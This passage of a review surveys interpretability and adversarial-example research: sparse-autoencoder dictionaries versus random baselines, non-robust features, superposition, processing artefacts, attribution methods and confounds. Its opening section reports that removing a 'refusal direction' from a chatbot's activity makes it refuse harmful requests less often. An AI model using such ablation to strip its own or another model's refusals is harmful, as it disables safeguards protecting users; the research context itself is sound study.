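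One study looked for the refusal direction in two dictionaries, one learned from web text and the other from chat data. This direction is the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse. More than 32 web-text entries were needed to approximate the direction better than a single chat entry did. The closest chat entry was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest web-text entry seemed to represent harm in general and was often active on words such as "bomb".

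This was hard to detect from the usual measures. On chat text, the chat autoencoder explained 81% of the variance in the model's activity and the web-text autoencoder explained 75%. On web text, they explained 74% and 81% respectively. A researcher who had only the web-text autoencoder would have seen a respectable reconstruction and might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of refusal.

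Kissane and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. An autoencoder trained on this base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chatbot with web text, so the text mattered more than the model in this comparison. The researchers suggest that requests a chatbot should refuse are rare on the web, so an autoencoder with a limited dictionary gains little from an entry for them.

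This is preliminary work on one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model and text. The explanation is plausible, however, because frequency also mattered in a test by Korznikov and colleagues. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

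An autoencoder's dictionary partly reflects what was common in its training text. Kissane and colleagues cite a claim by other researchers that adding text about biological weapons made an autoencoder learn more entries on that subject. If so, the number of entries about weapons is not a good measure of how much a language model has learned about them.

### Interventions and random dictionaries

One way to address these doubts is to change an entry and see whether the model behaves differently. Kissane and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction of the chat autoencoder's best refusal entry reduced refusals more than removing the direction of the web-text autoencoder's best one, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. This is good evidence that the entry's direction affects refusal, because a description based only on top passages would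 not predict the result.

Benchmark scores based on interventions are less convincing. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model, but Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on intact language models and fixed part of each autoencoder at random values. In one version, the directions in the dictionary were random, and training could adjust only when and how strongly each entry became active. In another, a random encoder largely determined which contexts activated an entry, and training adjusted the directions and thresholds.

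The test of causal editing used facts about cities. After "Paris is in France", for example, the experimenters replaced some of the entries active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A successful edit made the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives the main results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The first row uses a different type of autoencoder from the other two.

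| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of classifying text from one entry (guessing: 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

An autoencoder with random directions classified text as well as a trained one and lost only part of the causal editing score. In the editing test, a separate training process selects which entries to replace. With 73,728 directions available, that process can probably find a combination that works even if no single direction means anything.

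Korznikov and colleagues make the stronger claim that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is true mainly of a third version, in which training could move the directions but had to keep them close to their random starting points. It explained 0.79 of the variance, had an interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90, and reached 0.78 on causal editing at one setting. But "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training, so this version is a much weaker control than a random dictionary. Completely random directions did considerably worse at reconstruction and editing, so training the dictionary evidently contributes something.

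Stricter interventions also seem to separate trained dictionaries from random ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that random dictionaries come close to trained ones on several common measures but do worse when the task is specific and the experimenter may change only a few entries. This limit makes it harder to produce the desired effect by combining many meaningless directions.

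### Features that random models lack

Another reply is that trained models contain abstract features that random ones do not. The clearest evidence comes from chess. In work the survey describes, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a model that had learned chess from written lists of moves, then tried to work out the board position from the autoencoders' active entries. The best autoencoder scored 0.85 on the trained model, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders on a random model.

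Even there, the researchers had to exclude pieces on their starting squares, which an entry can predict without following the game. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the score was still 0.52 with these pieces included, but fell to 0.01 without them.

Heap and colleagues doubt that the chess result carries over to language. In text, individual words are rare and meaningful, so a random network gets readable entries from its input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or match any one symbol in the move list. A random chess model may therefore be an easier baseline to beat than a random language model.

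Some similar evidence comes from language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that finds features in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder, and tests it on random versions of three models. The method detected none of 175 features in two of them and 11 in the third, Mistral 7B. A search without features specified in advance found only one candidate, an incoherent group of words that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word embeddings that survive the random layers.

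Researchers have also begun to include random baselines from the start. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) specified in advance that its claim would stand only if a trained autoencoder significantly outperformed a random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It concludes that the learned features are responsible for its result, although the two dictionaries were imperfectly matched, with similar average numbers of active entries but very different distributions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks themselves, using autoencoders with random or shuffled parts and an artificial one that is correct by construction. A sound benchmark should rank the correct one far above the others.

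### Repeating the training

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) propose a different check in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each from different random starting values, on the activity of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They counted how often an entry from one autoencoder reappeared in the others, treating a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

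When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this with a random GPT-2, the share of stable entries collapsed, although its entries could still have high interpretability scores. Stability therefore distinguished trained from random models better than interpretability did. Removing stable entries from the trained model also affected its predictions more than removing unstable ones, even four times as many. Automatic descriptions of the unstable entries more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

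Unstable entries are not necessarily noise, because those of different autoencoders covered much the same part of the model's activity but divided it up along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, where several real features shared a space with too few dimensions to identify each one.

An entry that is stable across retraining may still depend on the choice of text. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every autoencoder the same text in the same order, so only the starting values differed. An entry that arose from a peculiarity of that text could reappear in all 96. Kissane and colleagues found their missing entry for refusal by changing the text. Retraining their web-text autoencoder from new starting values might never have produced a clear one, because the web text would still have contained few examples of refusal.

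## Adversarial examples: a pattern in the data or a product of the network

When an untrained language model yields readable features, part of the structure comes from the text and part may come from the network. Researchers have argued for longer over a similar question about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network recognised a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see.

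An attacker makes such an image through a process like training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters, raising the score of a wrong answer within a limit on the total change. The success of this search against one network is not very surprising. But accidental quirks of that network would not explain why the altered image often fools other networks too, including ones with different parameters and training data, or why they often give the same wrong answer.

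### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the attacks exploit real regularities in the images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. For some positive numbers ρ and γ, a feature is

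- useful if the average of y × f(x) is at least ρ;
- robustly useful if the average is still at least γ after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. Such a feature can be highly predictive yet easy to reverse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Each number averages 0.004 above the midpoint in photographs of cats and 0.004 below it in photographs of dogs, and the numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier using one number would identify the animal correctly 51.6% of the time, but one using the average of all 3,072 would be correct 98.7% of the time. Lowering every number by 0.008 would make a typical cat's average match a typical dog's, and nobody would notice the change. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs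 are strongly correlated, so real features of this kind would gain less from averaging.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The best-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They chose a new class for each training photograph and altered it slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
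3. They labelled the altered photograph with the new class. To a person, it now looked like a mislabelled picture.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, the old class determined the new one, so every cat might be labelled "deer". They also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

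| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the second network got 43.7% right, where guessing gives 10%. It must have learned a good deal from the faint alterations, because a network that learned from the visible content of its training images would label ordinary cats as deer and get almost everything wrong. For CIFAR-10, the permitted change was less than 1% of the brightness range if spread evenly over the image.

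### Removing the non-robust features

The other main experiment began with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that are altered at each step to fool it but keep their correct labels. This makes the network much harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues then used the resistant network to build a new dataset. For each original photograph, they altered an unrelated one until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the network's last layer before the output, and gave it the original's label. The unrelated photograph had no connection with that label, so in principle only the features that the resistant network used could predict the label.

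They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they built a second set of images using an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. The larger attack could change an image twice as much as the smaller one.

| Training | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
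| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the resistant network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made an ordinary network considerably more resistant, though adversarial training had a larger effect. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the filtered images did not simply encode the first network's parameters.

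Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the non-robust features belong to the data. A network can learn these features from altered images and then use them to classify new, ordinary photographs, which it could not do if it had only memorised accidents of the training set. This also explains why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn the same features. To support this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images, labelled with fixed new classes. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

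This would show that the features are in the dataset but, as in the two-hospital example, not that they come from cats and dogs. If CIFAR-10's photographs of different animals had come from sources with different cameras or file formats, a faint trace of the source would pass every one of these tests.

### Leaks, mixtures and plain bugs

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a series of comments and replies published in the online journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the experiment with mislabelled images was a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all an earlier model's mistakes, and it still learned to classify ordinary images correctly. Such mistakes reflect what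 the earlier model has learned. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, that cat probably resembles the dogs it has seen. In the original experiment, information could have leaked in the same way from the first network, which had trained on correct labels, into the second.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that this happens but replied that the alterations could carry information only about non-robust features. This seems a good answer to the objection that the result is trivial. But the first network still plays a large role, because everything the second network learned had first passed through it.

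In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned whether the alterations carried only non-robust features. An attack might also add a very faint version of something visible, such as the outline of an ear. He estimated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained when the new classes were random. The version with fixed classes is less open to this objection, because each image's strong visible content consistently points to the wrong answer and would outweigh a faint outline.

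A separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), described two ways to construct a non-robust feature. One is an ensemble, which combines many features that are nearly useless individually, like the 3,072 numbers in the invented example. The other is a containment, which mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. For example, a score could add the shape of the ears to a meaningless pattern of dots. It would predict "cat" because of the ears, but an attacker could reverse it by changing the dots.

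Containments matter because they satisfy the formal definition even though the dots have nothing to do with cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that containments cannot explain their results, because a network trained on altered dots would learn to rely on dots, which predict nothing in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) still finds a closer connection between robust and non-robust features than the original experiments suggest. In its experiments, a classifier that could learn only from non-robust features did much better than chance on images where only robust ones were useful. Non-robust features may therefore draw on the same underlying patterns as visible ones.

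Some adversarial examples appear to be defects of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on these examples could not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these attacks adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a particular set of parameters.

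### Do the features survive a change of training method?

All these networks learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the Purdue group that studied EEG) argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They used the filtering method to build robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, then trained networks on them with and without labels. The networks trained without labels learned to match two altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. The researchers then used a probe to identify each image's class from the network's activity.

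Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. On the small-image dataset Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels gave 0.880 for the robust version and 0.645 for the non-robust one. With a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise, the figures were 0.861 and 0.141. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

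The transfer results are good evidence that the training method matters. The usefulness scores are weaker evidence because an image in the non-robust set looks mostly like the unrelated photograph it was made from. Training without labels does little to favour the faint pattern that matches the label over the visible picture that does not, so a real but faint pattern could score badly. Li and colleagues also found that non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels transferred poorly to other methods. This could mean that each training method creates its own patterns, or that photographs contain many weak patterns and each method picks up different ones.

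### Interference inside the network

More recent accounts place at least part of the cause inside the network. They start from superposition, the overlap between features that sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle. If the directions of two features overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates the other. The network can usually ignore this interference because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many at the same time. If feature i overlaps with a target feature by eᵢ and the attacker raises it by dᵢ, the target rises by

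d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + d₃e₃ + …

With an overlap of 0.1 and a rise of 0.1, one feature adds only 0.01 to the target, but 50 such features add 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

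In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction. They could not measure superposition there, so they used a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing the network's activity as a substitute. The error was lower for attack-resistant networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a network's activity might become easier to reconstruct for many reasons.

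Even if superposition did fall, that would not favour their account over the earlier one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. If so, non-robust features in the data could still be the original cause of adversarial examples, and superposition would fall because the network had dropped those features.

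The clearest evidence for the network's role comes from an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. This made it possible to check whether an alteration had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. When the network had to represent the evidence with fewer numbers than there were classes, its representations of the classes overlapped. Attacks then succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one calculated from the overlaps. None of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the network had one number for each class. Since the extra room was enough to remove the weakness, the weakness did not require a fragile pattern in the data.

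The evidence from real photographs is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues examined how attacks on an image network trained on CIFAR-10 changed the scores of classes that were neither the right answer nor the target. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered it for "horse". When the network had to represent its ten classes with only two numbers, the overlaps between the classes' representations predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

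### Buckner's third possibility

Before these superposition studies, Buckner argued for a third category besides real patterns and noise, the processing artefact. Such artefacts are regular and repeatable, and they arise when an instrument transforms a signal from the world. They may predict something well and still mislead anyone who does not know how they arose.

One of his examples is the Doppler effect. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the driver hears a constant note. If the horn sounds at 400 Hz, the train moves at 30 metres per second and sound travels at 340, a person beside the track hears

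400 × 340 / (340 − 30) ≈ 439 Hz as the train approaches, and

400 × 340 / (340 + 30) ≈ 368 Hz as it leaves.

A naive listener might think the horn had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to calculate the train's speed. Forecasters use the same principle to measure the speed of approaching weather.

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a neural network does, because it comes from a calculation. A Fourier series represents a signal as a sum of smooth waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and +1, the series is

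(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …).

Any finite sum of these waves overshoots the signal just beside the jump. Adding waves makes the overshoot narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but its height levels off at about 9% of the jump.

| Number of waves | Highest point (true value: 1) | Overshoot as a share of the jump | Distance of the peak from the jump, as a share of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
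| 2 | 1.200 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.182 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 125 | 1.179 | 8.9% | 0.2% |

The overshoot is a reliable sign that the signal jumps nearby, but the signal itself never reaches 1.179. The overshoot results from the signal and the method together, because the same waves reproduce a smooth signal without this persistent error.

The third example comes from image generators. Some early ones enlarged a small grid of numbers by spreading each number over a patch of pixels. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap on every second pixel, which then receives two contributions instead of one. In two dimensions this leaves a faint checkerboard. Once researchers traced the pattern to this step, they could reduce it by resizing the grid and then filtering it.

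Buckner suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that some non-robust features are of this kind. He proposes sorting features first by whether they predict reliably and then by whether people can understand them. The ones people cannot understand would then be sorted into artefacts and inherent patterns. This last step cannot rely on how strange a pattern seems, because a pattern can be real even if people cannot perceive it. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

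Goh's containments would count as unwanted artefacts under this scheme, because one could always replace the mixture of ears and dots with the ears alone. Buckner compares the broader problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose invented property "grue" roughly means green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so we can't use past success to decide which property to rely on. For the same reason, we can't use held-out accuracy to distinguish a feature from its contaminated substitute.

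### Does artefact status depend on purpose?

Buckner adds that if artefacts are errors, whether a pattern counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose of the analysis, as with the sparkle of kidney stones in a sonogram. Doctors using a Fourier series to analyse a heart recording might welcome the Gibbs overshoot when timing the heartbeat, because it marks sudden changes. They would have to avoid it when measuring the heart's voltage for a pacemaker, since a jump of 1 millivolt would appear almost 0.09 millivolts too high. Similarly, the checkerboard spoils a generated picture but is a legitimate clue for a detector.

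In these cases, whether a pattern is harmful depends on the purpose, but its origin stays the same. The overshoot comes from using a finite number of waves, whether the doctor is measuring time or voltage. It therefore seems better to treat "processing artefact" as a claim about what caused the pattern and to decide separately whether the pattern is a nuisance. Otherwise, a researcher could reclassify an artefact as a discovery just by changing the question.

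The Doppler effect fits this causal definition less well than the other two examples. The shift arises from the relative motion of the train and the listener, so a perfect microphone beside the track would record it too. The shift accurately reflects that motion, even though it misleads people about the horn. The overshoot and the checkerboard, by contrast, depend on a processing choice that someone can change.

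### Changing the network or changing the data

Changing the processing should change a processing artefact. Averaging the successive sums of a Fourier series removes the Gibbs overshoot without changing the signal, and in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, giving the network more capacity removed the successful attacks. In the earlier cases, however, the artefact was in the data. A new network trained on the two-hospital images could learn the scanner's mark again, whatever its architecture. A particular network might ignore the mark, but it would still be there to learn until someone changed the images or collected better ones.

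This difference is harder to use as a test than it sounds. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks with different random starting values developed similar overlaps, because the images determine which classes look alike. In their artificial task, 98% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs had a strong common pattern of correlation, compared with 5% when the inputs were unrelated. A processing artefact can therefore recur across networks that compress the same data in the same way. New starting values do not remove the artefact, so researchers would have to change the processing step that produces it.

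A feature's disappearance after adversarial training also does not prove that the network created it. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to any fragile pattern, including the average brightness in the invented example, which is in the photographs by construction. Anyone could calculate that average from the files without training a network. Ilyas and colleagues could not calculate their non-robust features this way, because they had access to those features only through trained networks. A simple formula that recovered the classes from ordinary photographs would be much stronger evidence that such a feature was in the images, although the feature could still be a trace of how people took or stored the photographs.

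## Tests that separate the data question from the mechanism question

Researchers seldom have a simple formula for what a network has learned, so they usually begin with an attribution method, which can expose an artefact that nobody suspected. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. A heat map of the pixels' shares highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common on pictures of horses. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in models trained without labels. Researchers often reuse the features of such models, so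 one artefact may affect many later tasks.

LRP heat maps highlighted the watermark, but people recognised it as an artefact because they already knew what a horse was. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, accept that this judgement often depends on expert knowledge. They extended the search to datasets such as ImageNet, which have too many images for anyone to inspect every heat map. They partly automated the analysis so that a person has fewer heat maps to check. One of their remedies was to add an artefact to training images of every class and continue the training, so that the artefact no longer predicted any class.

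Anders and colleagues also describe a bias that comes from the investigator. Methods that measure a network's response to a chosen concept can test only what somebody already suspects, and searching individual heat maps depends on the examiner's perception. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting artefacts in training data. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the artefact was something like a blurred background. Many of the artefacts in the earlier cases, such as slow drift in an EEG signal, JPEG compression and the contrast setting of an X-ray, affect the whole input, so a heat map has no particular spot to highlight.

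### Watermarks with and without information

An attribution method can also highlight a watermark that is unrelated to the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In a confounded version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, and in a third version none did. The table gives the average AUC of 25 networks for each version.

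| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUC of the networks in the first row fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so these networks clearly relied on it. If heat maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should be much more prominent in these networks' heat maps than in the others'.

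Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, to the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever images the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, highlighted the watermark in much the same way.

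They then reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present, and a third did so for networks trained on confounded or balanced images. These methods were evidently sensitive to the size of the numbers that represent a pixel, which depends on how one chooses to store the image.

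Clark and colleagues conclude that the visual prominence of a structure matters far more than what the network has learned. This seems right for the methods and the one type of network they tested, at default settings. But some of the highlighted watermarks probably did affect the output. Networks that had never trained on a watermark had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half of the test images contained a watermark. A heat map that highlights the watermark may correctly identify something that affects such a network's output, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

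The same caution applies to the photographer's watermark in the horse pictures. It was informative, but its sharp, bright edges may also have made it easy to see in the heat map. A more direct test is to paste the watermark onto a picture of a car and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

### A useful input that contains no information about the answer

Even a perfectly accurate account of a model's calculation can mislead someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon. An example from Haufe and colleagues (2014) shows this with two inputs. Let s be the signal of interest and d an unrelated disturbance, each with an average of zero and a variance of one, and let

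y = s, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

For instance, x₁ could be an electrode that picks up both brain activity and eye movements, and x₂ an electrode beside the eye that picks up only the eye movements. The task is to estimate the brain activity, y. On its own, x₂ is useless for this, because it has no correlation with y. The best linear rule from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has an average squared error of 0.5. With both electrodes, one can subtract the disturbance:

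x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s.

This rule makes no errors and gives the two inputs weights of +1 and −1. A researcher who took the size of a weight as a sign of where the brain activity was would place half of it beside the eye. Setting x₂ to zero would seem to confirm this mistake, because the average squared error rises from 0 to 1. That result is the correct answer to the mechanism question, because the model does need x₂. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel a disturbance in another input.

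One remedy is to measure each input's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight in the model. Here the output is s, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so this measure excludes the eye electrode. Clark and colleagues trace this approach to Haufe's group. It distinguishes informative inputs from those that only help remove noise from other inputs, but it does not help with confounds. The mark in the corner of an X-ray would have a high covariance with the output of a model that used it, just as a real shadow would.

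A model that uses a suppressor is not taking a shortcut, and forcing it to ignore the suppressor could make it perform worse. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on balanced watermarks may have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, and they performed equally well on all three test sets. A suppressor can still fail in a new setting. If another laboratory's eye electrode recorded the disturbance at twice the strength, x₂ would equal 2d and the rule would give s − d.

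### Peaks and voids in maps of matter

In one case from cosmology, researchers did turn a network's features into a simple calculation. Matter between us and distant galaxies bends their light, which slightly distorts their apparent shapes, an effect called weak gravitational lensing. Astronomers can use the distortions of many galaxies to map this matter, most of which is invisible. The maps depend on how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps together. Researchers train networks to estimate both quantities from simulated maps, for which they know the true values.

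In *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018) looked at the small filters in a network's first layer. Some closely resembled standard filters that measure how sharply an image changes from one pixel to the next. Cosmologists already counted the peaks in maps of matter, where matter is densest, and sorted them by height. The filters gave the researchers the idea of sorting the peaks by steepness instead.

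| Method, on noiseless simulated maps | Typical error for the amount of matter | Typical error for clumping |
|---|---|---|
| Counting peaks by height | 0.0112 | 0.0228 |
| Neural network | 0.0055 | 0.0135 |
| Counting peaks by steepness | 0.0043 | 0.0097 |

The new method was more accurate than the network that inspired it. It also outperformed counting by height on noisy maps, though by a smaller margin. These results are strong evidence that steepness carries information in the simulated maps, which anyone can check without the network. They are weaker evidence that the network used steepness, because Ribli and colleagues took the filters from a second network, trained on coarser maps to make the filters easier to interpret, and because a filter in the first layer may have little effect on the final output.

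In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (2020), Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to a later network. Three of the methods highlighted the peaks. Two others, based on how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, highlighted regions with little matter, including the large empty regions called voids. To choose between the methods, they repeated the analysis after replacing the network's parameters with random numbers. One of the methods that had highlighted the peaks produced nearly the same heat maps for the random network as for the trained one, with a correlation of 0.88, so it was mostly reproducing the structure of the input. Only the two response-based methods gave heat maps with no significant correlation between the trained and random networks.

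The answer also depended on the noise in the maps. On noiseless maps, these two methods assigned 86% and 83% of the importance to regions with less matter than average. With the noise expected in real surveys, these shares fell to 13% and 2%, while the densest regions, more than three standard deviations above the average, received 36% and 68%. Noise hides faint detail in the emptier regions, so it makes sense for a network trained on noisy maps to rely on the peaks. Much of the apparent conflict between peaks and voids therefore comes from the choice of attribution method and the amount of noise.

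The philosophers Yao and Hagar discuss the conflicting results and conclude that such features should guide research and not count as evidence. The steepness study supports this advice, since the filters suggested a hypothesis and the evidence for it came from a separate calculation. But the advice is a little too strict, because a heat map that has passed the test with random parameters provides some evidence about what the network responds to. If the network also predicts well on new maps, those regions are somewhat more likely to carry information. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues cite an earlier study that found most of the cosmological information in large voids, in simulated maps with somewhat less noise. The network's preference for emptier regions agrees with that finding and should be given some weight. Neither result shows that the simulations match the sky.

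### Agreement between models trained on the same data

Two earlier studies, including the study of steepness, missed an artefact in the simulations. In *Weak lensing cosmology with convolutional neural networks on noisy data*, Ribli, Pataki and colleagues (2019) point out that every simulation had started from the same random arrangement of matter. Maps made from the same viewpoint therefore looked very similar, even when the simulated universes contained different amounts of matter. Randomly dividing the maps into training and test sets would put near-copies in both, so a network could do well by memorising the arrangement.

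Ribli and colleagues avoided this by keeping all maps from one viewpoint in the same set. They found that mixing the viewpoints would have overstated the accuracy of their new network, although it made no difference for the earlier, less accurate ones. The network also still worked when they ran new simulations with a different random arrangement. Training ten more networks on the original maps could not have shown that, because each of them could have memorised the same arrangement.

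An example with invented numbers illustrates the general point. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in one network and considers three explanations equally likely: the pattern comes from the phenomenon, it is a data artefact, or it is an accident of that network. Suppose also that if a pattern is in another network's training data, that network has a 90% chance of finding it, but it has only a 10% chance of reproducing an accident of the first network. Each row below assumes that the new networks found the pattern.

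| Evidence | Phenomenon | Data artefact | Accident of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three more networks, same data | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Then one network trained on another source, with a 20% chance of the same artefact | 83% | 17% | 0.0% |
| Or one trained on another source, with an 80% chance of the same artefact | 56% | 44% | 0.0% |

Training three more networks on the same data almost rules out the accident, but training a thousand would still leave the phenomenon and the artefact equally likely. Training a network on data from another source distinguishes between the two, and does so better when the new source is less likely to share the artefact.

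Triangulation means checking one conclusion with several methods. It works only if the methods would not all make the same mistake. The 10% in the example is too low for a processing artefact, which can recur across networks until researchers change the step that produces it. Attribution methods can also share an error. In the watermark study, all five methods highlighted watermarks that carried no information about the class. Adding a sixth that also responds to bright edges would only have made the result look more secure.

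### From the model back to its training examples

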